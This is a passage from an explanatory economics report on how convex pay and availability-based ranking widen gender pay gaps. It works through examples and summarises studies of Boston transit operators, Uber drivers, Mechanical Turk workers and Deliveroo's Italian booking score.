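Total pay is hours multiplied by pay per hour, so the ratio between the groups' total pay is the ratio of their hours multiplied by the ratio of their hourly pay. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

- ln(B's total pay ÷ A's total pay) = ln(B's hours ÷ A's hours) + ln(B's hourly pay ÷ A's hourly pay)

The first term on the right is the hours part. The other is the convexity part, which is zero when β = 1.

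| | Hours part | Convexity part | Sum | Convexity as a share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | −0.2877 | 0 | −0.2877 | 0% |
| β = 1.34 | −0.2877 | −0.0868 | −0.3745 | 23% |
| β = 2 | −0.2877 | −0.2429 | −0.5306 | 46% |

At β = 1.34, B works 25 per cent fewer hours and earns 8 per cent less per hour, so its total pay is 31 per cent lower, rather than the 33 per cent that adding the two percentages would give.

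The hours part is the same in every row because hours are fixed. An employer that switches to linear pay removes only the convexity part, so even at β = 2 more than half of the log gap would remain.

Goldin reports the share of female and male Michigan lawyers in each of four bands of weekly hours, which allows a rough estimate of how much of their pay gap the formula explains. If 25, 40, 50 and 60 hours stand for the four bands, the women averaged about 44 hours and the men 51. With β = 1.34, the formula then gives women 96 per cent of men's hourly pay and 82 per cent of their total pay, or 77 per cent if one averages logarithms, as Goldin's regressions do. The women actually earned 58 per cent of men's total pay. On the logarithmic basis, shorter weekly hours account for about a third of the gap in total pay and convexity for about an eighth. The rest must come from things the formula leaves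 out, such as weeks worked per year and career breaks. By itself, an elasticity of 1.34 produces a fairly small hourly gap between groups whose hours overlap as much as these.

### Equal averages, different spread

It's tempting to conclude that two groups with the same average hours will earn the same. They will if pay is linear, but not if it is convex. Compare group A with a group whose members all work 40 hours, which is also A's average. At β = 2, leaving out the constant c:

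- Half at 30 hours and half at 50: (30² + 50²) ÷ 2 = (900 + 2,500) ÷ 2 = 1,700
- Everyone at 40 hours: 40² = 1,600

The split group earns 6 per cent more for the same number of hours because going from 40 hours to 50 adds 900, while going from 40 to 30 takes away only 700. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, which Johan Jensen proved in 1906. For any convex function f, the average of f(h) is at least as large as f of the average h, and strictly larger if f curves upwards throughout and the values of h differ.

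The effect is small when the curve is gentle. At β = 1.34 the split group earns only 1.4 per cent more.

The same arithmetic applies to one person over time. If the software calculates pay week by week at β = 2, a worker who alternates between 30 and 50 hours earns 6 per cent more than one who works 40 hours every week. A parent whose childcare covers the same 40 hours every week cannot alternate in this way. If the software adds up hours over two weeks before applying the formula, the difference disappears.

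The variation in hours within each group slightly reduces the pay gap between A and B. Both groups have workers 10 hours above and below the average, but 10 hours is a larger proportion of B's average of 30 than of A's 40. If everyone worked their group's average, B would earn 56 per cent of A's total pay at β = 2, compared with 59 per cent in the example.

A group that works fewer hours on average can even earn more per hour if its members' hours vary enough. Suppose half of a group works 10 hours and half works 60. Its average is only 35, but at β = 2 its hourly pay is 24 per cent higher than A's, because most of its hours are worked in 60-hour weeks. An employer therefore needs the whole distribution of hours, not just the average, to work out how large the hourly gap will be and sometimes even which group it will favour.

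### Thresholds and rankings

Many employers use extreme forms of convex pay rather than a smooth curve. They pay a bonus above some number of hours, or rank people and give the best work to those at the top.

Suppose the employer goes back to €15 an hour for everyone and adds a weekly bonus of €100 for working at least 45 hours. Only A's 50-hour workers qualify. Group A now averages €650 a week, or €16.25 an hour, and group B still averages €450, or €15 an hour. B earns 92 per cent of A's hourly pay and 69 per cent of its total pay, almost exactly the same as with β = 1.34. Pay is linear in hours on either side of the threshold, so all the convexity comes from the jump at 45 hours. Somebody who goes from 44 to 45 hours works 2 per cent more and earns 17 per cent more, a local elasticity of between 7 and 8.

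The effect of a threshold depends heavily on where it falls, and one that looks lenient can disadvantage B more than a stricter one. If the bonus starts at 35 hours, half of each group gets it, and B earns about 3 per cent more per hour than A because the same bonus is spread over fewer hours. If it starts at 25, all of A but only half of B get it, and B earns 5 per cent less per hour than A.

Rankings depend only on the order of the workers, so the size of the difference in their hours is irrelevant. Suppose there are 50 people in each group and 25 on each of the four schedules, and the software gives the best routes to the people with the most hours. If there are 25 good routes, group A gets all of them. If there are 50, each group gets 25, since B's 40-hour workers come next. A's top workers could cut their week from 50 hours to 41 and still get all of the first 25 routes.

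The smooth formula also approaches a prize for the top rank as β grows. A 50-hour worker earns 1.25^β times as much as a 40-hour worker, which is 1.25 times as much at β = 1, about 9 times at β = 10 and about 87 times at β = 20. By then, nearly all the money goes to the people with the longest hours.

### Why small differences grow at the top

The example guarantees A's advantage at the top because only A has 50-hour workers. Real groups overlap much more, but a small difference between their averages can still make one group much more common among people above a high threshold.

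*Group Differences Demonstration*, an exercise in the online statistics textbook OnlineStatBook, describes a hypothetical hiring test that is slightly biased towards men. Both sexes' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the men's average is a tenth of a standard deviation higher (the standard deviation measures how widely scores vary). The employer hires only people who score at least two standard deviations above the women's average. About 2.9 per cent of the men and 2.3 per cent of the women pass, a ratio of 1.26 to 1. According to the exercise, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a ratio of 1.25 to 1 as adverse impact.

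The same calculation works for hours. The table compares two groups of the same size and shows how many people in the first pass a threshold for each person in the second who does. In the left-hand case, the first group has a slightly higher average. In the right-hand case, the averages are the same but the first group's spread is 10 per cent wider.

| Height of the threshold | Average higher by 0.1 standard deviations | Same average, spread 10% wider |
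|---|---|---|
| At the second group's average | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 1.26 | 1.52 |
| 3 standard deviations above | 1.38 | 2.37 |

A bell curve drops by a larger proportion with each step away from its centre, so shifting it sideways makes little proportional difference near the middle and more further out. If two bell curves have the same spread and averages d standard deviations apart, the ratio of the higher-average curve's height to the other's is e^(dz − d²/2) at a point z standard deviations above the lower average. This ratio grows exponentially with z, rising by about 10.5 per cent per standard deviation when d = 0.1. A wider spread has an even stronger effect at the extremes, so a group whose hours vary more can dominate the top places without working longer on average.

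Working hours do not follow a bell curve. In 2024, 37 per cent of employed people in the EU worked between 40 and 44.5 hours a week (Eurostat, *Actual and usual hours of work*, 2025), so a small change to a threshold in that range could move many people across it. Even so, the gap between men and women is much larger at long hours than on average. Men in full-time work averaged 39.6 hours and women 37.7, a difference of 5 per cent. But Walker and Yilmaz (2025), in *Watch the video*, report from Eurostat data that 9.3 per cent of working men and 3.6 per cent of working women regularly work 49 hours or more, a ratio of 2.6 to 1.

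These figures are not strictly comparable, because the averages leave out part-timers and the 49-hour shares include them. The self-employed also make up much of the group with very long hours (27.5 per cent of the self-employed work that long, compared with 3.4 per cent of employees), and most of them have no employer to pay them a bonus. The Michigan lawyers are a more uniform group. Among those working 15 years after graduation, 33 per cent of the men and 18 per cent of the women worked 55 hours or more. If a firm gave its best cases only to lawyers who worked those hours, a man would be 1.8 times as likely as a woman to be eligible.

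### When output differs or people change their hours

If longer weeks really do produce more per hour, so that output and pay both rise with h^1.34, everyone is paid in proportion to their output and B still earns 92 per cent of A's hourly pay. The formula gives the size of the gap, but somebody has to measure output to find out how much of the gap comes from paying for long hours themselves. If fatigue lowers hourly output in long weeks, as it did among the munitions workers Pencavel studied, even a constant hourly rate overpays the longest weeks.

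Employers often introduce these rewards to get people to work longer, so hours are unlikely to stay fixed. With the €100 bonus at 45 hours, B's 40-hour workers can earn €175 more by working five extra hours. If they all do so, B's hourly pay rises to €16.54, slightly above A's, and its total pay rises from 69 to 83 per cent of A's. But people with fixed care duties may not have five free hours a week, whatever the pay. If only the workers without such duties work longer, the gap between A and B shrinks, but a new one opens within B.

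Rankings work differently because the number of top places is fixed. If B's 40-hour workers go up to 51 hours, they displace A's 50-hour workers, who can then go up to 52. Both groups work longer for the same routes. This continues until one group has no more hours to give, which is more likely to be the group that had fewer hours available at the start.

Other people leave, which can make the pay gap look much smaller. If B's 20-hour workers quit, the rest of B all work 40 hours, and at β = 2 the group's hourly pay rises from 78 to 94 per cent of A's. But half of B has lost its jobs, and the remaining workers in both groups are paid the same relative to one another as before.

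Goldin's data suggest that departures of this kind are common among women with demanding degrees. Fifteen years after graduating, about 22 per cent of the Michigan women with children and a high-earning husband were out of the labour force, compared with 10 per cent of mothers with a lower-earning husband and almost none of the women without children. A high-earning husband makes it easier to stop work and is often away from home himself, so the pattern does not prove that the pay structure drove these women out. Goldin does find that people take longer breaks where breaks cost more. Among Harvard graduates, an 18-month break was associated with a 41 per cent fall in earnings for those with an MBA and a 15 per cent fall for doctors. After a birth, women with MBAs took the longest breaks and women doctors took some of the shortest. Goldin's explanation is that business jobs offered few shorter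 or more flexible schedules to come back to.

*Barriers to Gender Convergence* (Yanagimoto, 2026) studies these responses together in a model of married couples in Japan who jointly decide who works, in which kind of job and for how long. Women and men have the same range of abilities. "Regular" jobs pay in proportion to weekly hours raised to the power 3.62, up to 40 hours, so someone who works 20 hours earns only 8 per cent of full-time pay. "Non-regular" jobs pay a fixed hourly rate, 59 per cent of the full-time regular rate, and pay more than regular jobs below about 33 hours a week. Couples also divide housework and incur a penalty, representing a social norm, if the wife earns more than the husband.

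Yanagimoto then made pay in regular jobs linear and let the couples choose again. The gaps in hours and hourly pay below are differences between average logarithms, so they add up as the split for groups A and B does.

| Gap between men and women in the model | Convex pay in regular jobs | Linear pay in regular jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Share in work (percentage points) | 34 | 23 |
| Share in regular jobs (percentage points) | 62 | 40 |
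| Hours of those in work (logarithm) | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Hourly pay (logarithm) | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Linear pay removes 73 per cent of the gap in hourly pay but only 16 per cent of the gap in hours, because wives still do most of the housework. Adding the two rows gives a rise in working women's total pay from about 32 to 47 per cent of men's. When Yanagimoto instead kept pay convex and let couples buy affordable household help, the gap in hours fell to 0.42 and the gap in hourly pay fell to 0.10, the same as under linear pay.

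These numbers depend on a model that fits Japan only loosely. It reproduces about half of the actual hourly pay gap and overstates the gap in hours (0.77 against 0.49 in the survey data). Yanagimoto chose the very steep exponent, together with eight other parameters, to match facts such as the share of men in regular jobs, not by observing how pay changes with hours within a job. The simulation also raises pay for short weeks to the full-time hourly rate without accounting for the cost to employers.

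## Evidence from workplaces with identical rules for everyone

Yanagimoto's results come from a simulation, but economists also have detailed records from three real workplaces where men and women were paid under the same rules: Boston's public transport system, the ride-hailing company Uber, and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Workers did not negotiate their own pay, and managers had little or no power to favour anyone. Women still earned less than men in all three, though for different reasons.

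### Overtime on Boston's buses and trains

Bolotnyy and Emanuel (2021), in *Why Do Women Earn Less Than Men?*, studied 3,011 full-time bus and train operators at the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority from 2011 to 2017, using time cards that recorded every hour worked or taken off. About 30 per cent were women. A union contract fixed the wage, which rose with years of service. Operators chose their routes, shifts, holidays and overtime in order of seniority within their garage. Applicants had to declare that they were available 24 hours a day, seven days a week, so people with very little free time probably never applied.

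Men earned $1,447 a week on average. Women earned $160 less, or 89 cents for each dollar men earned. Their hourly wages were almost identical. The difference arose because men worked 1.5 more hours of overtime a week (83 per cent more than women) and took 1.3 fewer hours of unpaid leave (49 per cent less).

Overtime paid one and a half times the normal wage, which makes pay convex, but this premium accounts for only a small part of the gap. At the average wage of $32.68, differences in overtime and leave account for about $116 of the $160 gap, and only about $25 of that $116 comes from the overtime premium. If overtime had paid the normal rate, men would still have earned considerably more because they worked more. The gap also lasts into retirement, since pensions depend on an operator's three best-paid years. Men who retired during the study received about $46,700 a year and women about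 $41,400.

The most informative comparison is between two kinds of overtime, which pay the same rate. Operators can include some overtime in the schedules they choose every three months. When a colleague is absent or a vehicle breaks down, supervisors offer additional overtime, again by seniority, on the day or the day before.

| | Overtime planned three months ahead | Short-notice overtime |
|---|---|---|
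| Offers that men accepted | 34.6% | 9.5% |
| Offers that women accepted | 30.2% | 5.2% |
| Women's overtime hours compared with men's | 7–11% fewer | 40–48% fewer |
| The same, unmarried operators with dependents | about 6% fewer | about 60% fewer |

Men worked almost twice as many short-notice overtime hours as women, but only about 7 per cent more planned overtime hours. If women had simply wanted less overtime, they would likely have turned down both kinds.

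Planned and short-notice overtime differ in more than how much notice workers get. Planned overtime can be a few extra minutes built into a route, whereas Bolotnyy and Emanuel counted a short-notice offer only if the work lasted at least two hours. Only planned overtime counts towards the pension. Some people may therefore accept planned overtime but refuse a whole extra shift, however early they hear about it.

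Men also gained more from the overtime rules. The federal Family and Medical Leave Act lets employees take up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year for medical or family reasons, and many operators used it to avoid shifts they disliked. In weeks with a holiday shift, men took one more hour of this leave than usual and worked two more hours of overtime, while women took 1.8 more hours of leave and worked 1.2 more hours of overtime. Because overtime paid time and a half, the men came out about two hours' pay ahead and the women roughly broke even.

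The authority then made two changes to reduce absences and save money. In March 2016 it hired an outside company to check doctors' notes and how operators used their leave. In July 2017 it began to pay the overtime rate only for hours above 40 a week. Previously, it had paid that rate for any hours above eight in a day, so an operator could take Monday off, work a double shift on Tuesday and end the week with four hours' extra pay.

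The earnings gap was 12 per cent before the first change, 9 per cent between the first and second, and 6 per cent in the second half of 2017. It shrank largely because men lost a way to earn more, and women did not gain much. After the second change, men's overtime fell from about 40 hours a quarter to 10 and women's from about 20 to 10, though part of the fall was no doubt because some of the same hours no longer counted as overtime.

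The first change also made it harder to get time off. Women's unexcused leave rose from about 2 hours a quarter to 16 by the third quarter of 2017, while men's rose from 2 hours to about 6. Operators took this leave even though it can lead to suspension or dismissal. Departures rose from 7.4 to 10.3 a month, and women made up a slightly larger share of them. An hour of unexcused leave cancelled more trips than an hour of approved leave (0.27 compared with 0.18), presumably because supervisors had no warning, so passengers gained little.

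These are before-and-after comparisons at one employer, with no similar workforce under the old rules to compare against, and the figures for the second change cover less than six months. But overtime had been fairly steady for years until the new rule took effect, so the rule probably caused the drop.

### Speed, experience and location on Uber

Uber drivers choose their own hours, and no supervisor calls them in. *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2018) analysed the records of 1.87 million American drivers, 27 per cent of them women, from January 2015 to March 2017. Jonathan Hall, one of the paper's five authors, worked for Uber.

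Uber's pay system at the time was close to linear. In Chicago in 2017, a driver received $1.70 per trip plus 20 cents a minute and 95 cents a mile, and Uber multiplied the total when demand was high. The formula was the same for everyone and did not reward long hours or years of service. Uber also paid bonuses, some for completing a certain number of trips in a week, but all bonuses together made up less than 9 per cent of hourly earnings.

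Men nevertheless earned about 7 per cent more per hour than women who drove in the same city in the same week. Men also drove more, on average 18 hours a week compared with 13 for women, so their weekly earnings were almost 50 per cent higher. These figures include time spent waiting for a request but do not deduct costs such as petrol and Uber's commission. Newer drivers paid a higher commission, and women were more likely to be new, so the gap in earnings after commission was probably a little larger.

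To find the causes, Cook and colleagues looked closely at Chicago, where the gap was only 3.6 per cent when measured hour by hour. For each possible cause, they estimated how much men and women differed and how much that difference affected pay, holding the other causes constant. In early 2017, for example, male drivers averaged 19.5 miles an hour on trips and female drivers 18.8, a difference of about 4 per cent. Each extra 1 per cent of speed raised hourly pay by about 0.45 per cent. Multiplying the two gives 1.8 per cent, or half the gap, which is very close to the share Cook and colleagues report. They repeated the analysis in five other cities.

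| City | Hourly gap | Share due to speed | Experience | Location | Time of week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 3.6% | 48% | 36% | 28% | −7% |
| San Francisco | 9.8% | 43% | 42% | 2% | 0% |
| Boston | 5.2% | 42% | 38% | 15% | −3% |
| Houston | 3.3% | 99% | 41% | 17% | −9% |
| Detroit | 3.6% | 47% | 25% | 13% | 11% |
| Atlanta | 3.1% | 56% | 37% | 21% | 2% |

A negative share means the factor favoured women. The shares for Chicago add up to just over 100 per cent because women would have earned slightly more than men if all four factors had been equal.

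Speed has little to do with availability. Faster drivers finish a trip sooner and can start the next one. Cook and colleagues think men drive faster because they like to, since men also drive faster in a national travel survey, where hardly anyone earns more by doing so. Location matters mainly because drivers work near home and women were more likely to live in less profitable areas. Women also tended to avoid places with high crime or many bars, where pay was higher.

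The time of week when people drove made little difference to the pay gap between men and women in most cities. Men drove more late at night and women more on weekend afternoons, but women in Chicago didn't earn less because of it. This counts against the idea that women earn less because they can't work at the best-paid times, at least where people can choose to work at any hour of the week.

San Francisco has the largest gap in the table, and 1.65 percentage points of it remained after adjusting for all four factors. That remainder disappeared when Cook and colleagues left out bonuses. Uber had offered unusually large bonuses there to drivers who completed slightly more trips in a week than they had been averaging. These bonuses are the closest thing in the Uber data to a reward for availability, though this evidence comes from only one city.

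### When experience looks like a premium for long hours

Experience accounts for about a third of the gap in most of these cities, and it matters well beyond Uber. Drivers with more than 2,500 trips earned 14 per cent more per hour than those with fewer than 100, mostly because they had learned where to drive and which requests to turn down. Men and women learned equally fast per trip, but at their average pace in the United States, men took 79 weeks to reach 2,500 trips and women took 115. Many never got that far, since 77 per cent of women and 65 per cent of men stopped driving within six months.

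This kind of learning can make linear pay look convex. Suppose two drivers of the same age both started a year ago, and one drives 10 hours a week and the other 30. At a typical 1.75 trips an hour, the first has completed about 875 trips and the second about 2,600. Based on the returns to experience in Chicago, the second driver now earns about 6 per cent more per hour. Uber pays both drivers by the same formula, and they differ only in what they have learned, but an economist who knew only their ages, start dates and weekly hours would conclude that Uber pays a premium for long weeks.

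Cook and colleagues show that this happens in practice. When they first used a driver's age as a stand-in for experience, as many studies do, drivers who worked 30 or more hours a week seemed to earn 9 per cent more per hour than those who worked fewer than 10. When they measured experience by the number of past trips instead, the long-hours drivers earned 7 per cent less per hour. Someone who drives eight hours a week can choose the most profitable hours, while a full-time driver also has to work slow ones, such as Tuesday mornings.

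Studies that measure experience in years may therefore overstate how convex pay is. Two lawyers who graduated 15 years ago would count as equally experienced. But if one has worked 60 hours a week and the other 40, for 50 weeks a year, the first has worked 45,000 hours and the second 30,000. A higher hourly rate for the first lawyer may be a return on the extra 15,000 hours of practice. Goldin's estimates for the Michigan lawyers could be overstated for this reason, even the lower one that adjusts for job history, because her data did not count every hour.

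If so, making cases easier to hand over would not remove the whole premium. Part-timers could catch up on skill only through better training or more time.

The Uber result has two limitations. First, drivers are nearly perfect substitutes for one another, so Goldin's model predicts no premium for long hours on Uber, and the absence of one doesn't show that lawyers' pay is proportional to their hours. Second, experience depends partly on how much time a driver has had to work. A mother who drives 10 hours a week because she has no childcare will earn less per hour next year than a man who drives 30. Adjusting for experience explains how she comes to earn less, but the underlying cause is still her lack of time.

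### Interruptions on Mechanical Turk

On Mechanical Turk, employers post tasks such as labelling an image and pay a fixed price for each. People work at home whenever they like, and employers see only an identification code, so they don't know whether a worker is a man or a woman. In *The Gender Wage Gap in an Online Labour Market* (2023), Adams-Prassl, Hara and colleagues used records from 2015 to 2017, collected by a browser plug-in that some workers had installed to track their hourly earnings. They used first names to infer the sex of 1,805 workers, who had completed 1.6 million tasks.

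Women earned about 20 per cent less per hour than men. They chose similar tasks at similar prices and completed about as many each month (272, compared with 257 for men), so neither poorly paid tasks nor lack of experience can explain the gap. They took longer on each task, averaging 2.25 minutes compared with 1.95 for men.

Adams-Prassl and colleagues traced much of this to interruptions. Women took longer breaks between tasks and completed fewer in one sitting. These hourly rates exclude the breaks themselves, because the clock runs only from when a worker accepts a task until they submit it. But both men and women work more slowly after a break and speed up as they do more tasks in a row. The pattern also held in comparisons of the same person's tasks at different times, so it isn't just that slow workers take more breaks.

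The gap was 0.18 on a logarithmic scale after adjusting for the kind of task and the worker's experience. It fell to 0.09 after also adjusting for breaks and other work patterns, so fragmented work accounts for about half of the gap (48 per cent). The remaining gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but the sample may just be too small to measure it precisely.

Two further results support the explanation. Most tasks come in large batches of similar items, where getting into a rhythm helps, and the gap in those was 0.18. In one-off tasks such as surveys, it was only 0.03. If women were generally slower or more careful, they should have earned less on both. Adams-Prassl and colleagues also surveyed 711 of the workers and found no significant gap between men and women without children. Mothers completed 80 fewer tasks per sitting than fathers and paused 1.33 minutes longer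 between tasks.

The evidence is weaker than the number of tasks suggests, because a comparison of men and women depends on the number of people. Several results are significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the difference between parents and non-parents is borderline. The workers had chosen to install the plug-in, which appeals mostly to beginners. Recorded task times include interruptions, such as picking up a crying baby, so some apparently slow work may be time away from the task. The time stamps were based on the server's location, so it is impossible to tell whether women worked at worse times of day.

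### What the three workplaces imply about convex pay

In Goldin's model, pay rises more than proportionally with hours because handovers between workers reduce output. In all three workplaces, handovers reduce output very little. A bus runs just as well with a different qualified driver, Uber passengers rarely care who picks them up, and anyone can label the next image in a batch. Women's lower pay in these workplaces must therefore have other causes.

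Uber fits the model because long hours earned no premium there, yet it still had a 7 per cent pay gap. That gap is about the same size as the one Goldin found among pharmacists, whose pay is also nearly proportional to hours worked. When workers can easily substitute for one another, the penalty for short hours may disappear while differences in speed, skill and location remain.

Boston is better evidence for the effect of notice. Overtime there paid the same premium whether or not operators knew about it in advance, yet the difference between men's and women's hours was several times larger at short notice. Timing hardly mattered at Uber, but a driver who can't work tonight can earn much the same at some other time, whereas a Boston operator who turns down tonight's shift loses it. Having to accept work immediately may put people with care duties at more of a disadvantage than the hour of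 the day does.

Evidence from Mechanical Turk shows that uninterrupted time can affect hourly earnings, a factor Goldin's model largely leaves out. Pay was exactly proportional to output, but workers produced more in an uninterrupted hour than in an hour of short bursts. Those with more continuous time therefore earned more per hour, although no employer had decided to reward continuity. If the site had also given its best-paid batches to the fastest workers, parents, who were interrupted more often, would have lost income both from producing less per hour and from getting worse-paid work.

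None of the three workplaces ranked people by availability, so they can't show how large a gap such a ranking produces. But gaps of 7 to 20 per cent can arise without one, so finding a gap of that size in a system that uses an availability score doesn't prove that the score caused all of it.

### Preference or constraint

Economists disagree about what to call the behaviour behind these gaps. The women in Boston may have turned down short-notice shifts because they preferred to be at home, or because nobody else could collect the children.

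One way to study this is to measure how much pay people will give up to avoid a bad schedule. Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, did so while recruiting for a real call centre in 68 American metropolitan areas. They asked applicants to choose between two versions of the job. One was Monday to Friday from nine to five. The other had a different schedule or location, and they randomly varied the difference in pay, up to $5 an hour. They estimated how much applicants valued the schedule from the share who chose each job at each difference in pay, and corrected for the fact that about a quarter of applicants weren't reading carefully.

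In one version, the employer set the schedule a week in advance and could include evenings and weekends. The average applicant would have given up $3.41 an hour, or 20 per cent of pay, to avoid this schedule. Women would have given up an average of $4.27 and men $2.11. Most applicants wanted a normal working week and placed little or no value on choosing their own hours, the kind of freedom that Uber offers.

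Applicants disliked irregular hours mostly because they included evenings and weekends. They disliked a job with irregular hours just as much when the hours stayed the same every week ($3.42), and they would have given up $3.27 to avoid regular weekend work. Mas and Pallais detected no additional dislike of unpredictability. This does not rule out the Boston finding about notice, because a week's notice is much longer than a phone call on the day of the shift. Mas and Pallais point out that they did not test on-call work or anything with less than a week's notice.

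These valuations support an argument that pay gaps can exaggerate how much worse off women are. Suppose the irregular job pays $3 an hour more than the nine-to-five one. A man with the average male valuation of $2.11 takes it, and a woman with the average female valuation of $4.27 turns it down. He now earns $3 an hour more than she does, but he is only 89 cents an hour better off after counting the evenings he gives up, and she has the job she prefers at those wages. On this view, the extra $3 is fair compensation for unpleasant hours.

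The argument is much weaker if the $4.27 isn't mainly a matter of taste. Suppose $3 of it is what the woman would have to pay a babysitter, while the man's wife looks after their children for free. The woman would then mind the evening work itself less than he does ($1.27 against $2.11), but turn the job down because of the childcare cost. She would make the same choice on the application form whether the $4.27 reflected taste or childcare, so the experiment can't be used to distinguish the two.

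Mas and Pallais could not ask job applicants about children, but they put similar choices to a nationally representative panel. Women with a child under four would have given up 38 per cent of their pay to avoid the employer-set schedule, compared with 30 per cent for other women. Men with a child that age would have given up 24 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for other men. None of these differences is statistically significant, though the pattern is consistent with childcare being the obstacle.

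Part of the dispute is only about the meaning of "preference." Cook and colleagues attribute the Uber gap largely to preferences, but they define a preference as the best choice a person can make given their constraints. By that definition, a mother who stops driving at three because school ends then has a preference for short hours. Their paper has no information about drivers' children, so it can't separate what drivers want from the limits childcare puts on them.

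The other two studies offer some evidence that constraints matter. Women in Boston accepted nearly as much overtime as men when they had three months to arrange it, which suggests that they wanted the money. A preference for predictable evenings could produce the same pattern, but a mild preference would not easily explain why people would risk dismissal for unexcused absences. On Mechanical Turk, mothers were the ones who worked in short bursts, and women were more likely than men to call it extremely important that they could only work from home.

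The gap in Boston was still 10 per cent among operators without dependents, compared with 11 per cent overall, so children cannot be the whole explanation. Among the most senior operators, who had nearly free choice of schedules, 28 per cent of women had a weekend shift, compared with 35 per cent of men. Bolotnyy and Emanuel identified dependents from tax forms, which would miss an ailing parent or a grandchild, and the average operator was 47. They conclude that they can't fully separate preference from constraint.

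A better test is to relax the constraint and see whether people's choices change, as they did after the French reform of school timetables. But one reform that freed up a little time can't show how much of the overall gap is due to constraints.

Schedules of this kind may explain little of the pay gap between men and women in the whole economy. Mas and Pallais calculate that even if people had to give up 20 per cent of their pay for a regular schedule and another 20 per cent to work from home, the resulting gap would be only about 2 per cent. Women value these arrangements more but are only slightly more likely to have them. Among hourly workers, 17 per cent of women and 19 per cent of men have irregular schedules set by their employer. However, the calculation compares pay between jobs and leaves out rewards for availability within a single job, such as first pick of the daytime orders.

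When a reward for availability lowers what workers earn for the hours they do work, their reasons for being unavailable at other times matter less than it may seem. Dana, a courier who does not work evenings, might be caring for a child or might just like her evenings free, but neither is a reason to pay her less for her daytime deliveries.

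## How work-allocating software rewards availability

Some companies rank workers by availability, which nobody did on Boston's buses, on Uber or on Mechanical Turk. These companies do it in three ways. Some use an explicit score to decide who books shifts first or who appears first in a customer's search. Some give a bonus or a status to people who complete a certain amount of work. Others train a model to predict something they want, such as completed jobs, and the model scores workers higher for long hours and quick replies because these happen to predict that outcome.

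### Deliveroo's booking score

The food delivery company Deliveroo used an explicit score in Italy until November 2020. Its workings are unusually well documented because three trade unions sued over it, and the court described them in its order of 31 December 2020 (Tribunale di Bologna, 2021).

Every Monday, riders could open a calendar and book sessions for the following week. The 15 per cent of riders with the best statistics got access at 11:00, the next 25 per cent at 15:00 and the remaining 60 per cent at 17:00. Later groups chose from the sessions that earlier groups had left.

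Two measures decided which group a rider belonged to:

- Reliability fell when a rider booked a session and did not attend it. Attending meant logging in within the first 15 minutes, and the app only allowed this from inside the delivery zone.
- Peak participation counted how often a rider was available between 20:00 and 22:00 on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays, when people order the most food.

Deliveroo based these statistics on 14 days of work and never told the court how it combined the two.

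Peak participation counted only work done in six hours of the week, so a rider who worked every weekday lunchtime for a year would have scored nothing on it. Those hours include small children's bedtime, mostly on the days when American parents spend the most time with a child in their care, according to time diaries.

The hours a rider could book depended heavily on the rider's group. Antonio Prisco, a rider who testified for the unions, had been in all three. He could book up to 40 hours a week in the 11:00 group, between 13 and 17 in the 15:00 group, and one or two, sometimes none, in the 17:00 group. If every rider had booked what Prisco could, the top 15 per cent would have held 56 per cent of the hours and the bottom 60 per cent would have shared 8 per cent. The true distribution was probably less extreme, because these figures rest on one rider's recollection and many riders would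 not have wanted 40 hours.

Prisco also described how he dropped from the 15:00 group to the 17:00 group. His reliability went from 86 to 81 per cent after he cancelled some weekend sessions with less than 24 hours' notice. By his own figures, he lost about nine-tenths of the hours he could book. Deliveroo told the court that late cancellations did not affect a rider's statistics, but it warned riders on its own website that they could. Its only witness, Martino Madelli, conceded that this was possible, if uncommon, through the participation measure, and the judge sided with Prisco.

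Most commentators call the booking system "Frank", as Fondazione Marco Biagi's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* does. Deliveroo said in court that Frank was a different program, which assigned orders and had nothing to do with riders' statistics. The judge ruled on the booking system.

### Absences without reasons

The judge objected that the score treated all absences alike. A rider who couldn't be bothered to turn up lost as much as one who was ill, on strike or looking after a sick child. Deliveroo argued that this was appropriate for self-employed people, whose reasons were none of its business. Tribunale di Bologna held that indirect discrimination typically comes from treating different situations identically. The judge did not object to having a booking system or to encouraging people to cancel early.

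Deliveroo argued that a rider who was ill could log in and then refuse every order, which would leave the reliability figure intact. But logging in meant travelling to the delivery zone, which a parent at home with a feverish child couldn't do. The company also pointed out that booking was optional, because riders could log in without a booking whenever a session had room. Prisco said he had never found room. The judge thought this alternative was probably marginal, at least in some places, and that it would not excuse the booking system anyway.

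Madelli's testimony then undermined the claim that the software could not consider reasons. Deliveroo restored a rider's statistics in two situations: after an accident that stopped the rider from working consecutive shifts, and after a technical failure of its own site. It had a program that simulated attendance in such cases. The judge concluded that the company could have done the same for illness or childcare and had decided not to.

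The case was mainly about strikes. The judge treated striking as an expression of personal belief, a ground that Italian equality law protects, and she applied the same reasoning to illness, disability and caring for children. She found that the rule could put people at a disadvantage but did not determine how large the disadvantage was. Her order contains no figures comparing parents with other riders, or women with men, and she made no finding about sex.

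Fernández Sánchez (2021), in *Frank, el algoritmo consciente de Deliveroo*, reports that some lawyers criticized the judge for condemning Deliveroo for potential harm without identifying anyone who had suffered it. Fernández Sánchez rejects this criticism because European case law does not require an identifiable victim. Purificato (2021), in *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm*, also describes the system as potentially discriminatory. A finding of potential disadvantage may well be enough for a court, but it does not show how much less the affected riders earned.

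The judge awarded the unions €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision on its website and an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. Deliveroo said that statistics had not affected who could book when since 2 November 2020, two months before the ruling. Vice's *Court Rules Deliveroo Used 'Discriminatory' Algorithm* quotes the company as saying the ruling concerned "a historic optional booking model" that it no longer used anywhere, and reports its statement that riders could now work whenever they liked without booking. The judge still ruled on the old system because the company had never accepted that it was unfair and the unions were also asking for damages.

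### Who appears first in a search

On marketplaces for household jobs and freelance work, customers choose the worker, but the company decides whom they see first. According to Taskrabbit's guidance *How Search Ranking & Tasker Analytics Work*, last updated in May 2024, workers rise in the search results as they accept and complete more tasks. Workers near the top typically receive more invitations, but their rank falls if they do not accept them. Only the past 30 days count towards rank, except for customer reviews, which are permanent.

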